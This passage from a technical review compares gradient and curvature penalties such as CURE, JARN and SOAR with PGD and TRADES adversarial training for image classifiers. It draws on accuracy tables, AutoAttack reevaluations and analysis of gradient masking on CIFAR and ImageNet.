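| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
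| PGD-7, trained at ε = 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7, trained at ε = 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.50 | 58.37 | 2.69 | 9.85 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 87.38 | 66.05 | 19.63 | 9.89 |
| "Free" adversarial training, m = 2 | 93.18 | 77.39 | 36.05 | 1.91 |
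| "Free" adversarial training, m = 8 | 80.06 | 65.91 | 38.52 | 2.04 |

"Free" adversarial training reduces compute by using the same backward pass for the attack and the weight update, and it trains on each batch m times in a row.

Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training beat their best models by about 5 points at both attack sizes. In their results, the lead is 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. Only the network adversarially trained at 2/255 and tested at 8/255 had a lead close to 5 points, at 4.8. In an earlier version of the paper, which did not include that network, they gave the gap at 8/255 as about 12 points.

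The network trained with PGD at 2/255 beat the best penalised network on clean accuracy and at both attack sizes. Its 1.7-point lead could be chance with 1,000 images, but the penalty's only advantage was still training time. Some of PGD's extra training time may have been unnecessary, because an attack limited to 2 brightness levels hardly needs seven steps of up to 2 levels each. The seven steps added 8.76 hours to ordinary training, or about 1.25 hours per step. At that rate, training with two steps (PGD-2) would take about 4.6 hours, less than the penalty took. Finlay and Oberman did not report a run with fewer steps.

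The earlier version argued for the penalty with an "improvement ratio", which is the relative increase in the average distance to an adversarial image divided by the relative increase in clean error. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty scored 5.31 with λ = 0.1 and 3.78 with λ = 1, while PGD training at 8/255 scored 1.88. This ratio strongly favors methods that barely raise clean error, including PGD training at a small ε. The ratio computed from the later version's ℓ2 distances is above 10 for PGD training at 2/255, compared with 4.86 for the better of the two ℓ2 penalties. The penalties' apparent advantage came from comparing them with PGD training at a single, large ε.

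In tests with ℓ2 attacks, a network with a strong ℓ2 penalty beat the PGD-trained networks. The average change needed to fool it was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for PGD training at 8/255. But its clean accuracy was lower (79.69% versus 83.67%), and the PGD-trained network had trained against ℓ∞ attacks rather than ℓ2 attacks.

### Why did the exact penalty do worse?

Training with the exact gradient penalty took nearly twice as long as with the finite-difference version and produced a much less robust model. With λ = 1, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 19.63% for the exact penalty and 41.31% for the finite-difference version. This gap suggests that finite differences are not just a faster way to compute the same penalty.

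The difference depended heavily on h, the distance over which the finite-difference version measures the slope. Finlay and Oberman give h = 0.01 as their default, but their best result used h = 0.1. With λ = 1 throughout, they found:

| Step length h | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60.32 | 15.80 |
| 0.001 | 74.16 | 21.35 |
| 0.01 | 85.53 | 30.09 |
| 0.1 | 90.98 | 41.31 |
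| 1 | 94.49 | 16.14 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, h = 0.1 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about half a brightness level, and h = 1 changes it by about 4.6 levels. The choice of h therefore mattered as much as the choice of λ, and h needs tuning too. The 41.31% is the best result from five settings, so it may slightly overstate how well the penalty works.

Finlay and Oberman attribute the benefit to the curvature that a finite step picks up and an exact gradient at a single point misses. That may be part of the reason, but the exact penalty also seems to have done little to reduce gradients. In the ℓ2 experiments with λ = 1, it reduced the average gradient norm only from 3.05 to 2.75, while the finite-difference version reduced it to 0.35. Two versions of the same penalty with the same weight should have had more similar effects. The exact version may have needed a much larger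 λ, but Finlay and Oberman tried only 0.1 and 1.

The networks in these tests also used ReLU, a function applied between layers that sets negative values to zero and so has a kink at zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that gradient penalties depend critically on using smooth functions between layers, so the exact penalty's poor result may not apply to networks with such functions.

### Was the robustness real, and did it extend to ImageNet?

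Using three attacks besides PGD made gradient masking more likely to be noticed. PGD found the smallest adversarial change for most images, but one of the other attacks found it for a significant share, so a score based on PGD alone would have been too high.

Finlay and Oberman also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines a distance within which no attack can change the result. For the network with a strong ℓ2 penalty, this certified 53% of images as correctly classified within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, compared with 10% for an undefended network. Two methods designed for this kind of certificate reached 60% and 74%. The guarantee covers the vote and not the network on its own, but hidden gradients can't produce it, so it is good evidence that the penalty made the network less sensitive.

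On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 penalty in about 34 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. With λ = 1, robust accuracy at 2/255 rose from 9.79% to 47.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.06% to 89.74%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was only 4.07%. These are top-5 accuracies, which count an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure on leaderboards, counts only the highest-scoring class and would be lower.

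The ImageNet experiment did not include a PGD-trained network for comparison because training one would have taken too long. The experiment showed that a gradient penalty was practical on a large dataset and gave some robustness to small attacks, but not how much robustness was lost by using the penalty instead of PGD training.

### CURE: from an observation to a penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined how adversarial training changes the loss. They fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-18 on DeepFool images for 20 epochs and measured the curvature of the loss around 100 CIFAR-10 test images before and after. Their measure was the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, one for the curvature in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions. A few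 eigenvalues were very large before fine-tuning and far smaller afterwards, so the loss around each image became much closer to linear.

The effect also appears in the networks' accuracy under attack. At ε = 4/255, the original network's robust accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20. When the loss is nearly linear, FGSM's single step lowers accuracy almost as much as PGD-20's twenty steps, because the gradient's direction hardly changes between steps.

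They support the link between curvature and robustness with a bound. Suppose that the loss near an image is quadratic, with gradient g and largest curvature ν, and that the network makes an error once the loss has risen by c. The smallest change that causes an error then has an ℓ2 length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the guaranteed distance to an error is 0.33 for ν = 12 and 0.5 for ν = 4, and it approaches 1 as ν falls to zero. Two images can therefore have the same loss and gradient but very different guaranteed distances. Their curvature penalties would differ even though their gradient penalties would be the same.

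The lower curvature of adversarially trained networks could be a side effect of the training rather than the cause of their robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore reduced curvature directly, without training on adversarial images, to see whether this would make a network robust. Their method, CURE, fine-tunes a normally trained network for 20 epochs with a curvature penalty. It computes the loss gradient at each clean training image and at a point a distance h away in the direction of the gradient's sign, then adds γ times the squared length of the difference between the two gradients to the ordinary loss. The distance h grows from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs.

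"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" penalizes curvature along the gradient direction. It sets the penalty weight γ to 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network. Its measurements support using the gradient direction, because the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would give about 0.02.

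The scale of h is less clear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say pixel values run from 0 to 255, so h = 1.5 would change each value by only 0.03 brightness levels. If their code used values from 0 to 1, the change would be about 7 levels, close to the attacker's limit of 8. The larger step fits better with their stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

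### How close did CURE come?

On CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.3 | 45.8 |

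CURE raised robust accuracy from nothing to about 83% of the PGD-trained figure on the ResNet-18 and 90% on the WideResNet. This strongly supports the idea that low curvature contributes to robustness and is not just a side effect. CURE was less convincing as a replacement for PGD training. Its robust accuracy was 7.4 points lower on the ResNet-18, with slightly better clean accuracy, and 4.4 points lower on the WideResNet, where its clean accuracy was also 4.2 points lower.

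The result on SVHN was similar. A ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 91.1% clean accuracy and 28.4% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 12/255, compared with 93% and 33% for adversarial training. The adversarial training figures came from another group's paper.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the WideResNet for gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 40 or 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, so the attack had nearly converged. Robust accuracy was higher, at 44.5%, under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. If gradient masking had weakened PGD, SPSA would probably have lowered accuracy further than PGD did, because it doesn't rely on the true gradients. The two attacks also reached similar losses on all but a few images in a batch of 1,000.

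These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they don't establish the exact score. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, is a harder test.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that the gap remains because adversarial training controls features of the loss beyond its second derivatives, or because they did not choose the best γ and h. The first guess is plausible because CURE compares gradients at only two points, while a PGD attack can change direction at every step and end anywhere within ε. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) pursued a related idea with a local-linearity penalty in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. The second guess is also plausible because h mattered so much for the finite-difference gradient penalty. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning may also have been too few.

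### Were the baselines strong enough?

The PGD figures in the CURE comparison match those Mądry and colleagues had published for their own two networks. The smaller network's layers had 16 to 64 filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer), compared with 64 to 512 in a standard ResNet-18. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks benefit more from PGD training, so a PGD-trained standard ResNet-18 would probably have scored above 43.7%, and the true gap on that architecture was probably wider than 7.4 points.

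TRADES gives an idea of how much wider the gap is. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 with β = 5 had almost the same clean accuracy as CURE's, but its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 50.64%, more than 14 points higher. TRADES was stronger than plain PGD training in their tests and trained for longer than CURE's 20 epochs of fine-tuning, so the choice between a penalty and an attack doesn't explain the whole difference.

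Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had a better-matched baseline in the network they fine-tuned on DeepFool images, which had the same architecture as their smaller CURE network and was also fine-tuned for 20 epochs. But they reported its PGD-20 accuracy only at ε = 4/255, and their main comparison for CURE was at 8/255. Testing both networks with the same attack would have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of a short schedule.

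Finlay and Oberman's comparison is the most reliable of the four because they trained both methods on one architecture and tested them with the same attacks. Their baseline was also stronger, reaching 53.98% at 8/255, about 8 points above the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. A better training recipe could explain this, or their attacks may have been weaker at that perturbation size, in which case the penalty's score is too high as well. Published figures for PGD training on CIFAR-10 differed by up to 10 points between these papers, as much as most of the gaps they report between the penalties and PGD training. Finlay and Oberman's 12.7-point gap at 8/255 is therefore better evidence than the smaller gaps reported for CURE, although it too comes from single training runs and, for the penalty, from only two values of λ.

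## Which of those scores held up under AutoAttack?

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 networks, including both CURE networks and one that Qin and colleagues had trained with a local-linearity penalty. They also tested JARN. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which trains a classifier so that its input gradients look like photographs. The table compares these with PGD training and TRADES. All the scores are for CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 for the rest. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of filters.

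| Training method | Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | Published robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 | −2.90 |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 | −2.60 |
| Local-linearity penalty | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 | +0.03 |
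| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 | −15.24 |

Croce and Hein got the CURE networks from the people who trained them, and retrained JARN from its released code. They did not test the networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Jakubovitz and Giryes, or Finlay and Oberman, so their results are not a direct test of the early gradient and Jacobian penalties.

### CURE and the local-linearity penalty

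CURE's robust accuracy fell about as much under AutoAttack as PGD training's did. CURE did make models robust, but its published scores overstated that robustness by an amount that was normal at the time.

The comparison slightly favors CURE, though. Both CURE scores came from PGD-20, and Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for their large network under that attack, not the 47.04% listed here. Starting from 45.8%, PGD training lost only 1.8 points under AutoAttack, and its lead over CURE on the large networks grew from 4.4 points to 5.5.

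The scores for the four separate attacks show where the extra loss came from:

| Training method | APGD on cross-entropy (%) | Targeted APGD on DLR (%) | Targeted FAB (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.65 | 33.70 | 34.08 | 43.46 |
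| Local-linearity penalty | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 |
| JARN | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |

On both CURE networks, the stronger cross-entropy attack hardly changed the published score. The targeted DLR attack accounted for the whole drop, and the other three attacks succeeded on no image where it had failed. The PGD-trained network lost only half a point between the cross-entropy and DLR attacks. But this network may be unusual, because a PGD-trained ResNet-50 in the same evaluation lost 2.4 points, not far from CURE's 3.2.

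These numbers show no sign of gradient masking in CURE. Square was much less effective than the gradient-based attacks. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps with three very different step lengths, with and without momentum. Gradient masking usually makes gradient attacks much more sensitive to step length, but CURE's WideResNet scored between 41.58% and 42.33% in all six versions, a narrower range than the PGD-trained network's 44.81% to 46.46%.

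The local-linearity network was the only one of the 49 whose score did not fall. Qin and colleagues had already tested it with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The network's score of 52.84% almost matches TRADES and is well above PGD training, but its training includes an inner search within ε, so the result isn't evidence that a penalty can work without one.

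These results may be hard for other groups to reproduce. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) report that they could not reproduce CURE's published accuracy with either an open-source implementation or their own. They also cite another group's failure to reproduce the local-linearity results. AutoAttack confirms that the tested networks are robust, but it doesn't show whether the training method works reliably.

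### Why JARN's robustness disappeared

JARN started from an observation about adversarially trained networks: their input gradients loosely resemble the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training for image-like gradients would produce robustness in return. They call the loss gradient a Jacobian, although their method does not use the full matrix of class-score derivatives. It works like a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones:

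1. Add random noise of up to ε to a training image and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to it.
2. Pass this gradient through a small extra layer that maps it into the range of ordinary pixel values.
3. Show the result to a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from these processed gradients.
4. Update the classifier to label the image correctly and also to fool the discriminator.

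Step 4 needs double backpropagation but no attack. Chan and colleagues used the method only in the last quarter of training and measured 217 seconds per epoch, compared with 704 for PGD-7 training.

In the JARN paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, JARN's robust accuracy fell from 50.0% under PGD-5 to 27.6% under PGD-10 and 15.5% under PGD-20. This steep decline suggested that more steps would lower it further, whereas the PGD-trained network had nearly levelled off, with 47.3% under PGD-10 and 45.9% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts was enough to reduce JARN's accuracy to 1.89%.

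Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by attacking JARN with images made against a PGD-trained network. Accuracy on those images was 76.7%, far above the 15.5% under direct attack, so they concluded that JARN did not rely on masking. The AutoAttack results are consistent with that conclusion, since both APGD attacks succeeded on nearly every image, while accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack was 71.43%. JARN's gradients did lead to adversarial images, but a 20-step attack stopped too early to reach most of them, and a test for masking can't detect whether an attack has converged.

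JARN did better when combined with single-step adversarial training. This version scored 46.7% under PGD-20, compared with 45.9% for PGD-7 training, and took 294 seconds per epoch. Croce and Hein did not test it. Its score fell by 5.1 points between PGD-10 and PGD-20, while the PGD-trained network's fell by 1.4, so it would probably have scored lower than that network under a longer attack.

Chan and colleagues also trained a network with a plain gradient penalty, and it scored 0% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy stayed close to the undefended network's (95.7% versus 95.0%), as in the TRADES paper's test of the same penalty. The penalty was most likely too weak to matter.

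### SOAR: 56% under PGD-20, at most 18% under AutoAttack

SOAR extends the gradient penalty by one order. A gradient penalty treats the loss near an image as a straight line, while Ma and colleagues add the curvature:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀ∇²L δ

Here g is the loss gradient and ∇²L the matrix of second derivatives. They wanted to penalise the highest value of this expression within ε, but finding it exactly under an ℓ∞ limit is computationally intractable. They therefore replaced the ℓ∞ region with the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it, whose radius is √d · ε for an image with d values, or 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This leads to an upper bound, and to the penalty

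((dε² + 1)/2) · ‖Hz‖

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with the gradient added as an extra row and column, and z is a random vector. One random vector per image was enough in practice, and a finite difference between two gradients supplies the curvature.

Applying the penalty at the clean image caused clear gradient masking. Robust accuracy was 89.24% under PGD-20, but only 2.86% on adversarial images made against an ordinary network. Ma and colleagues explain this with logistic regression, a model with a single output probability p. If the correct label is 1, the loss gradient contains the factor p − 1 and the curvature contains p(1 − p). At p = 0.999, both factors are about 0.001 in magnitude, so the model can shrink the penalty almost to zero by becoming very confident, without becoming less sensitive.

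To fix this, they moved each training image by a single-step attack of up to ε/2 and computed both the loss and the penalty there. SOAR therefore combines a penalty with adversarial training, using only one attack step per update. FOAR, their first-order version, is an ℓ1 gradient penalty that also starts from a single-step attack. They trained a small network, ResNet-10, and averaged three runs.

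| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | APGD on cross-entropy (%) | Targeted APGD on DLR (%) | Targeted FAB (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 training | 80.64 | 42.86 | 41.57 | 38.99 | 39.68 | 47.84 |
| TRADES | 75.61 | 45.38 | 44.69 | 40.27 | 40.64 | 46.16 |
| FOAR | 65.84 | 32.28 | 31.15 | 27.56 | 27.92 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 53.40 | 18.25 | 20.22 | 35.94 |

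SOAR was 13 points more accurate than PGD training under PGD-20 but 21 points less accurate under the targeted DLR attack. Ma and colleagues give no combined AutoAttack score for SOAR, but it could not exceed 18.25%, and it would be lower if the other attacks fooled the model on any of the remaining images. Against ℓ2 attacks of size 1.74, SOAR's accuracy was 51.37% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.97% under the DLR attack.

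They suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, that some masking may remain, or that the second-order approximation may hold only for smaller attacks. Their confidence measurements support the masking explanation. On clean images, the SOAR network's top class had an average probability of 97.7%, compared with 70.3% for the PGD-trained network. Such high confidence would help explain why the DLR attack was so much more effective than the cross-entropy attack. Square was also more effective than the cross-entropy attack, which is one of the warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

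Some of SOAR's robustness was real. An undefended ResNet-10 scored about 0.1% under PGD-20, and at ε = 4/255 SOAR's lowest score was 52.64%, compared with 60.11% for PGD training. Ma and colleagues count 7 network passes per update for SOAR and 22 for PGD-10 training, but an epoch on a WideResNet took longer with SOAR (26.5 minutes) than with PGD-10 (19 minutes). They say a faster implementation is possible. They also had to remove batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values between layers, because SOAR brought no meaningful robustness to networks that had it.

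FOAR's PGD-20 score held up better than SOAR's. Its accuracy fell 4.7 points between PGD-20 and the DLR attack, close to the 3.9-point drop for PGD training. But FOAR's robust accuracy was low, and its clean accuracy was 15 points below that of PGD training.

### One network, several penalties

Comparing CURE, JARN and SOAR means comparing different architectures and training recipes. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, trained the same ResNet-18 with several methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Their own method builds low curvature into the network. It measures curvature relative to slope, as

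C = ‖∇²L‖ / ‖∇L‖

so that multiplying the loss by a constant leaves C unchanged. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network's C can't exceed a sum that depends only on the curvature and steepness of its layers. They therefore penalise the layers instead of the loss around each image. They replace ReLU with a smooth function that has an adjustable bend β:

s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βx))/2)

This activation function is close to ReLU for large β and becomes the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero. Training lowers β where possible, and two other changes limit how much the other layers amplify their inputs. This penalty doesn't need double backpropagation.

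The main test was ℓ2-bounded PGD, and the adversarial baseline was trained on three-step ℓ2 PGD at ε = 0.1. The accuracies are averages of two runs, except in the Square and APGD column.

| Training method | Clean (%) | ℓ2 PGD, ε = 0.1 (%) | ℓ2 PGD, ε = 0.2 (%) | Targeted APGD / Square (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.42 | 37.55 | 16.11 | 22.1 / 52.9 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.16 | 39.72 | 17.66 | 23.7 / 52.2 | 160 |
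| Gradient penalty | 77.20 | 61.06 | 38.09 | 50.3 / 64.7 | 270 |
| CURE | 76.48 | 61.28 | 39.04 | 50.1 / 63.5 | 500 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 77.29 | 63.36 | 42.70 | 52.5 / 64.7 | 350 |
| ℓ2 PGD training | 76.96 | 64.70 | 44.98 | 55.2 / 66.9 | 500 |

Models trained with the penalties kept most of the robustness of PGD training, scoring 3 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack's targeted APGD attack. Srinivas and colleagues ran only that attack and Square, not all of AutoAttack, and do not give the attack size for either. CURE took as long per epoch as three-step PGD training, which agrees with the pass counts.

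Low curvature alone did almost nothing for robustness. The low-curvature network had about a quarter of the ordinary network's C, but its average gradient was slightly larger, and its accuracy under attack rose by only about 2 points. For a loss that is roughly quadratic near the image, Srinivas and colleagues show that a change of length r can raise the loss by at most about

r · ‖∇L‖ · (1 + ½ · r · C)

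A small C keeps the bracket near 1, but the slope still multiplies it. In their measurements, CURE more than halved the average gradient, from 19.7 to 8.9, exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, and ended with a higher C (116 against 89). At least in these runs, CURE's robustness may have come as much from reducing the loss's slope as from reducing its curvature.

These attacks were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR image moves each value by less than one brightness level. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can change the image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 length. Penalties that rely on the slope at the image should do best at small attack sizes, but the gradient penalty's deficit still grew from 3.6 points at 0.1 to 6.9 at 0.2.

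The choice of settings matters too. Srinivas and colleagues picked the strongest penalties that did not reduce clean accuracy. When they combined CURE with a gradient penalty, without using attacks in training, accuracy under targeted APGD rose to 60.8%, compared with 55.2% for PGD training, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. PGD training at a larger ε would probably have given a similar tradeoff, but they did not report such a run.

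### When a penalty needs more than AutoAttack

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. It fails most clearly on networks whose output jumps as the input changes, so that gradients carry little information, and on networks with random components, which need attacks that average over many runs. Sensitivity penalties in their usual form create neither problem. For the local-linearity network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack with 180 restarts, which suggests that its fixed budget is adequate when the loss surface is smooth.

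For most image classifiers, the choice of attack may have little effect on the overall conclusions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models using FGSM and PGD, and found that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. But it mainly compared ordinary, adversarial and self-supervised training. For SOAR, the simple attack ranked the methods in the wrong order.

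A large gap between a network's accuracies under the separate attacks is a good reason to design an attack for that network. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered SOAR's accuracy by 35 points, and another loss might lower it further. An adaptive attack on such a network would work on the raw class scores, try several losses and step lengths, and continue until more steps and restarts stopped lowering the accuracy. It would also try more target classes on datasets with many classes, since AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. CURE is much less of a concern because its scores barely changed with the step length and the two strongest attacks against it agreed to within half a point.

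## Why did a gradient penalty come close to PGD training on ImageNet?

Under AutoAttack, the larger CURE network was about 5.5 points less robust than a PGD-trained one on CIFAR-10, and no penalty had yet competed with PGD training on ImageNet. At ECCV 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues presented one that did. They trained a Swin-B with a plain gradient penalty and no adversarial images. It reached 92% of the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained Swin-B, and each training batch took 37% less time.

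### The loss and the main result

The training loss was

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation by which the software divides pixel values before they reach the network. With both weights set to 1, the expression would be the linear estimate of the loss under the worst attack at 4/255. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 give the penalty 1.5 times as much influence relative to the loss, as if the attack size were 6/255.

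Both networks started from a normally trained Swin-B and trained for 100 epochs. They followed a recipe that Liu, Dong and colleagues developed for PGD training in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). It uses AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and keeps a running average of the weights. It also alters the training images heavily, for example with mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels.

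| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 |
| PGD-3 training | 77.20 | 56.12 |

The penalised network was 4.54 points less robust than the PGD-trained one and 0.58 points more accurate on clean images. A heavier penalty narrowed the robustness gap slightly but lowered clean accuracy.

### Checks for gradient masking

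Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in several checks on the penalised network. Adding two attacks to AutoAttack, an untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and an untargeted FAB, raised the attack's success rate by only 0.08 points. Doubling the steps of every attack except Square raised it by 0.02 points. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on PGD-100 images made against the PGD-trained network, but about 54% when PGD-100 attacked it directly, so its own gradients were more useful to an attacker. Its accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew.

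The drop from 54% under PGD-100 to 51.58% under AutoAttack is also normal. Liu and colleagues' PGD-trained Swin-B dropped from 60.2% to 57.3%. SOAR, by contrast, lost 35 points when the attack switched from cross-entropy to DLR. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't give a separate score for the gradient-free Square attack, but the 51.58% looks about as reliable as a typical score for PGD training.

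### What happened to the loss around each image?

With a gradient penalty, the loss could still bend upwards a short distance from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this bending on ImageNet validation images, which the networks had not trained on. They used two measures, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction and the linearity error. For the linearity error, they took two random points within ε of the image and compared the loss at a point between them with a straight-line interpolation of the losses at the two points.

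| Training method | Average gradient (ℓ2 norm) | Average curvature | Average squared linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| PGD-3 training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

The penalty reduced curvature almost as much as PGD training did, although its loss has no curvature term. This is the most direct explanation of why the penalty came close to PGD training. On this network, a small slope at the image came with a nearly linear loss around the image, so the straight-line estimate was a reasonable guide to how much an attack could raise the loss.

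The two robust networks still differed away from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image gradually towards its PGD-5 version and tracked the loss along the way. The slope and curvature of the loss started out similar in both networks but rose faster in the penalised one, whose loss ended up higher. PGD training uses images from this region. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images, meaning that its loss is well behaved at those images but less so nearby.

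Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already linked single-step adversarial training to a gradient penalty for small attacks, and a newer theorem supports a similar link. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-layer ReLU networks for binary classification. Their objective closely resembles adversarial training and matches it exactly for one choice of loss. They let the amount of data and the network width grow while ε and the strength of weight regularisation shrink at matched rates. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible clean loss. If several classifiers tie, training favours one with a low average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, balanced against a measure of the network's complexity.

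In that limit, adversarial training therefore acts like an ℓ1 gradient penalty. The theorem gives no value of ε below which this holds for a deep network, and 4/255 may or may not be small enough. It also covers only the best possible weights, not whether gradient descent can find them. Finding those weights seems to be the main difficulty with penalties on ReLU networks.

### Why do jumps in the derivative hurt a penalty?

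GELU and SiLU are smooth activation functions that can replace ReLU. They have a similar overall shape, but their slopes change gradually, while ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU is s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swin Transformers use GELU.

The difference matters because double backpropagation takes the network's slope with respect to its input and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Take a single unit with output s(wx + b), where w = 2, b = −1.9 and x = 1, so wx + b = 0.1. With ReLU, the unit is on and its slope is 2. Lowering b by a little more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is w · s″(0.1), and ReLU's second derivative s″ is zero everywhere except at the kink. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore leaves b unchanged, even though lowering it would help.

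With SiLU, the same unit has a slope of about 1.10 and a second derivative of about 0.5. Lowering b by 0.1 reduces the slope by about 0.1, and gradient descent can use that change. In a full network, the loss gradient also depends on b through the predicted probabilities, so a ReLU network's biases do receive some gradient signal, but that signal doesn't reflect units switching on or off.

Mathematically, ReLU's second derivative is an infinitely tall and narrow spike at zero. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation leaves this spike out. The networks in that study are trained to satisfy physical equations, so their loss, like a gradient penalty, contains derivatives with respect to the input. The study found that ReLU made the loss surface very noisy, and concludes that ReLU would be a poor choice even if the spike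 were restored.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a related explanation. When a small change in the weights flips a ReLU unit, the gradient penalty jumps, so a step that should lower the penalty may not. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, described the same jumps in ReLU networks but argued that they are not a big problem in practice.

### The test on ResNet-50

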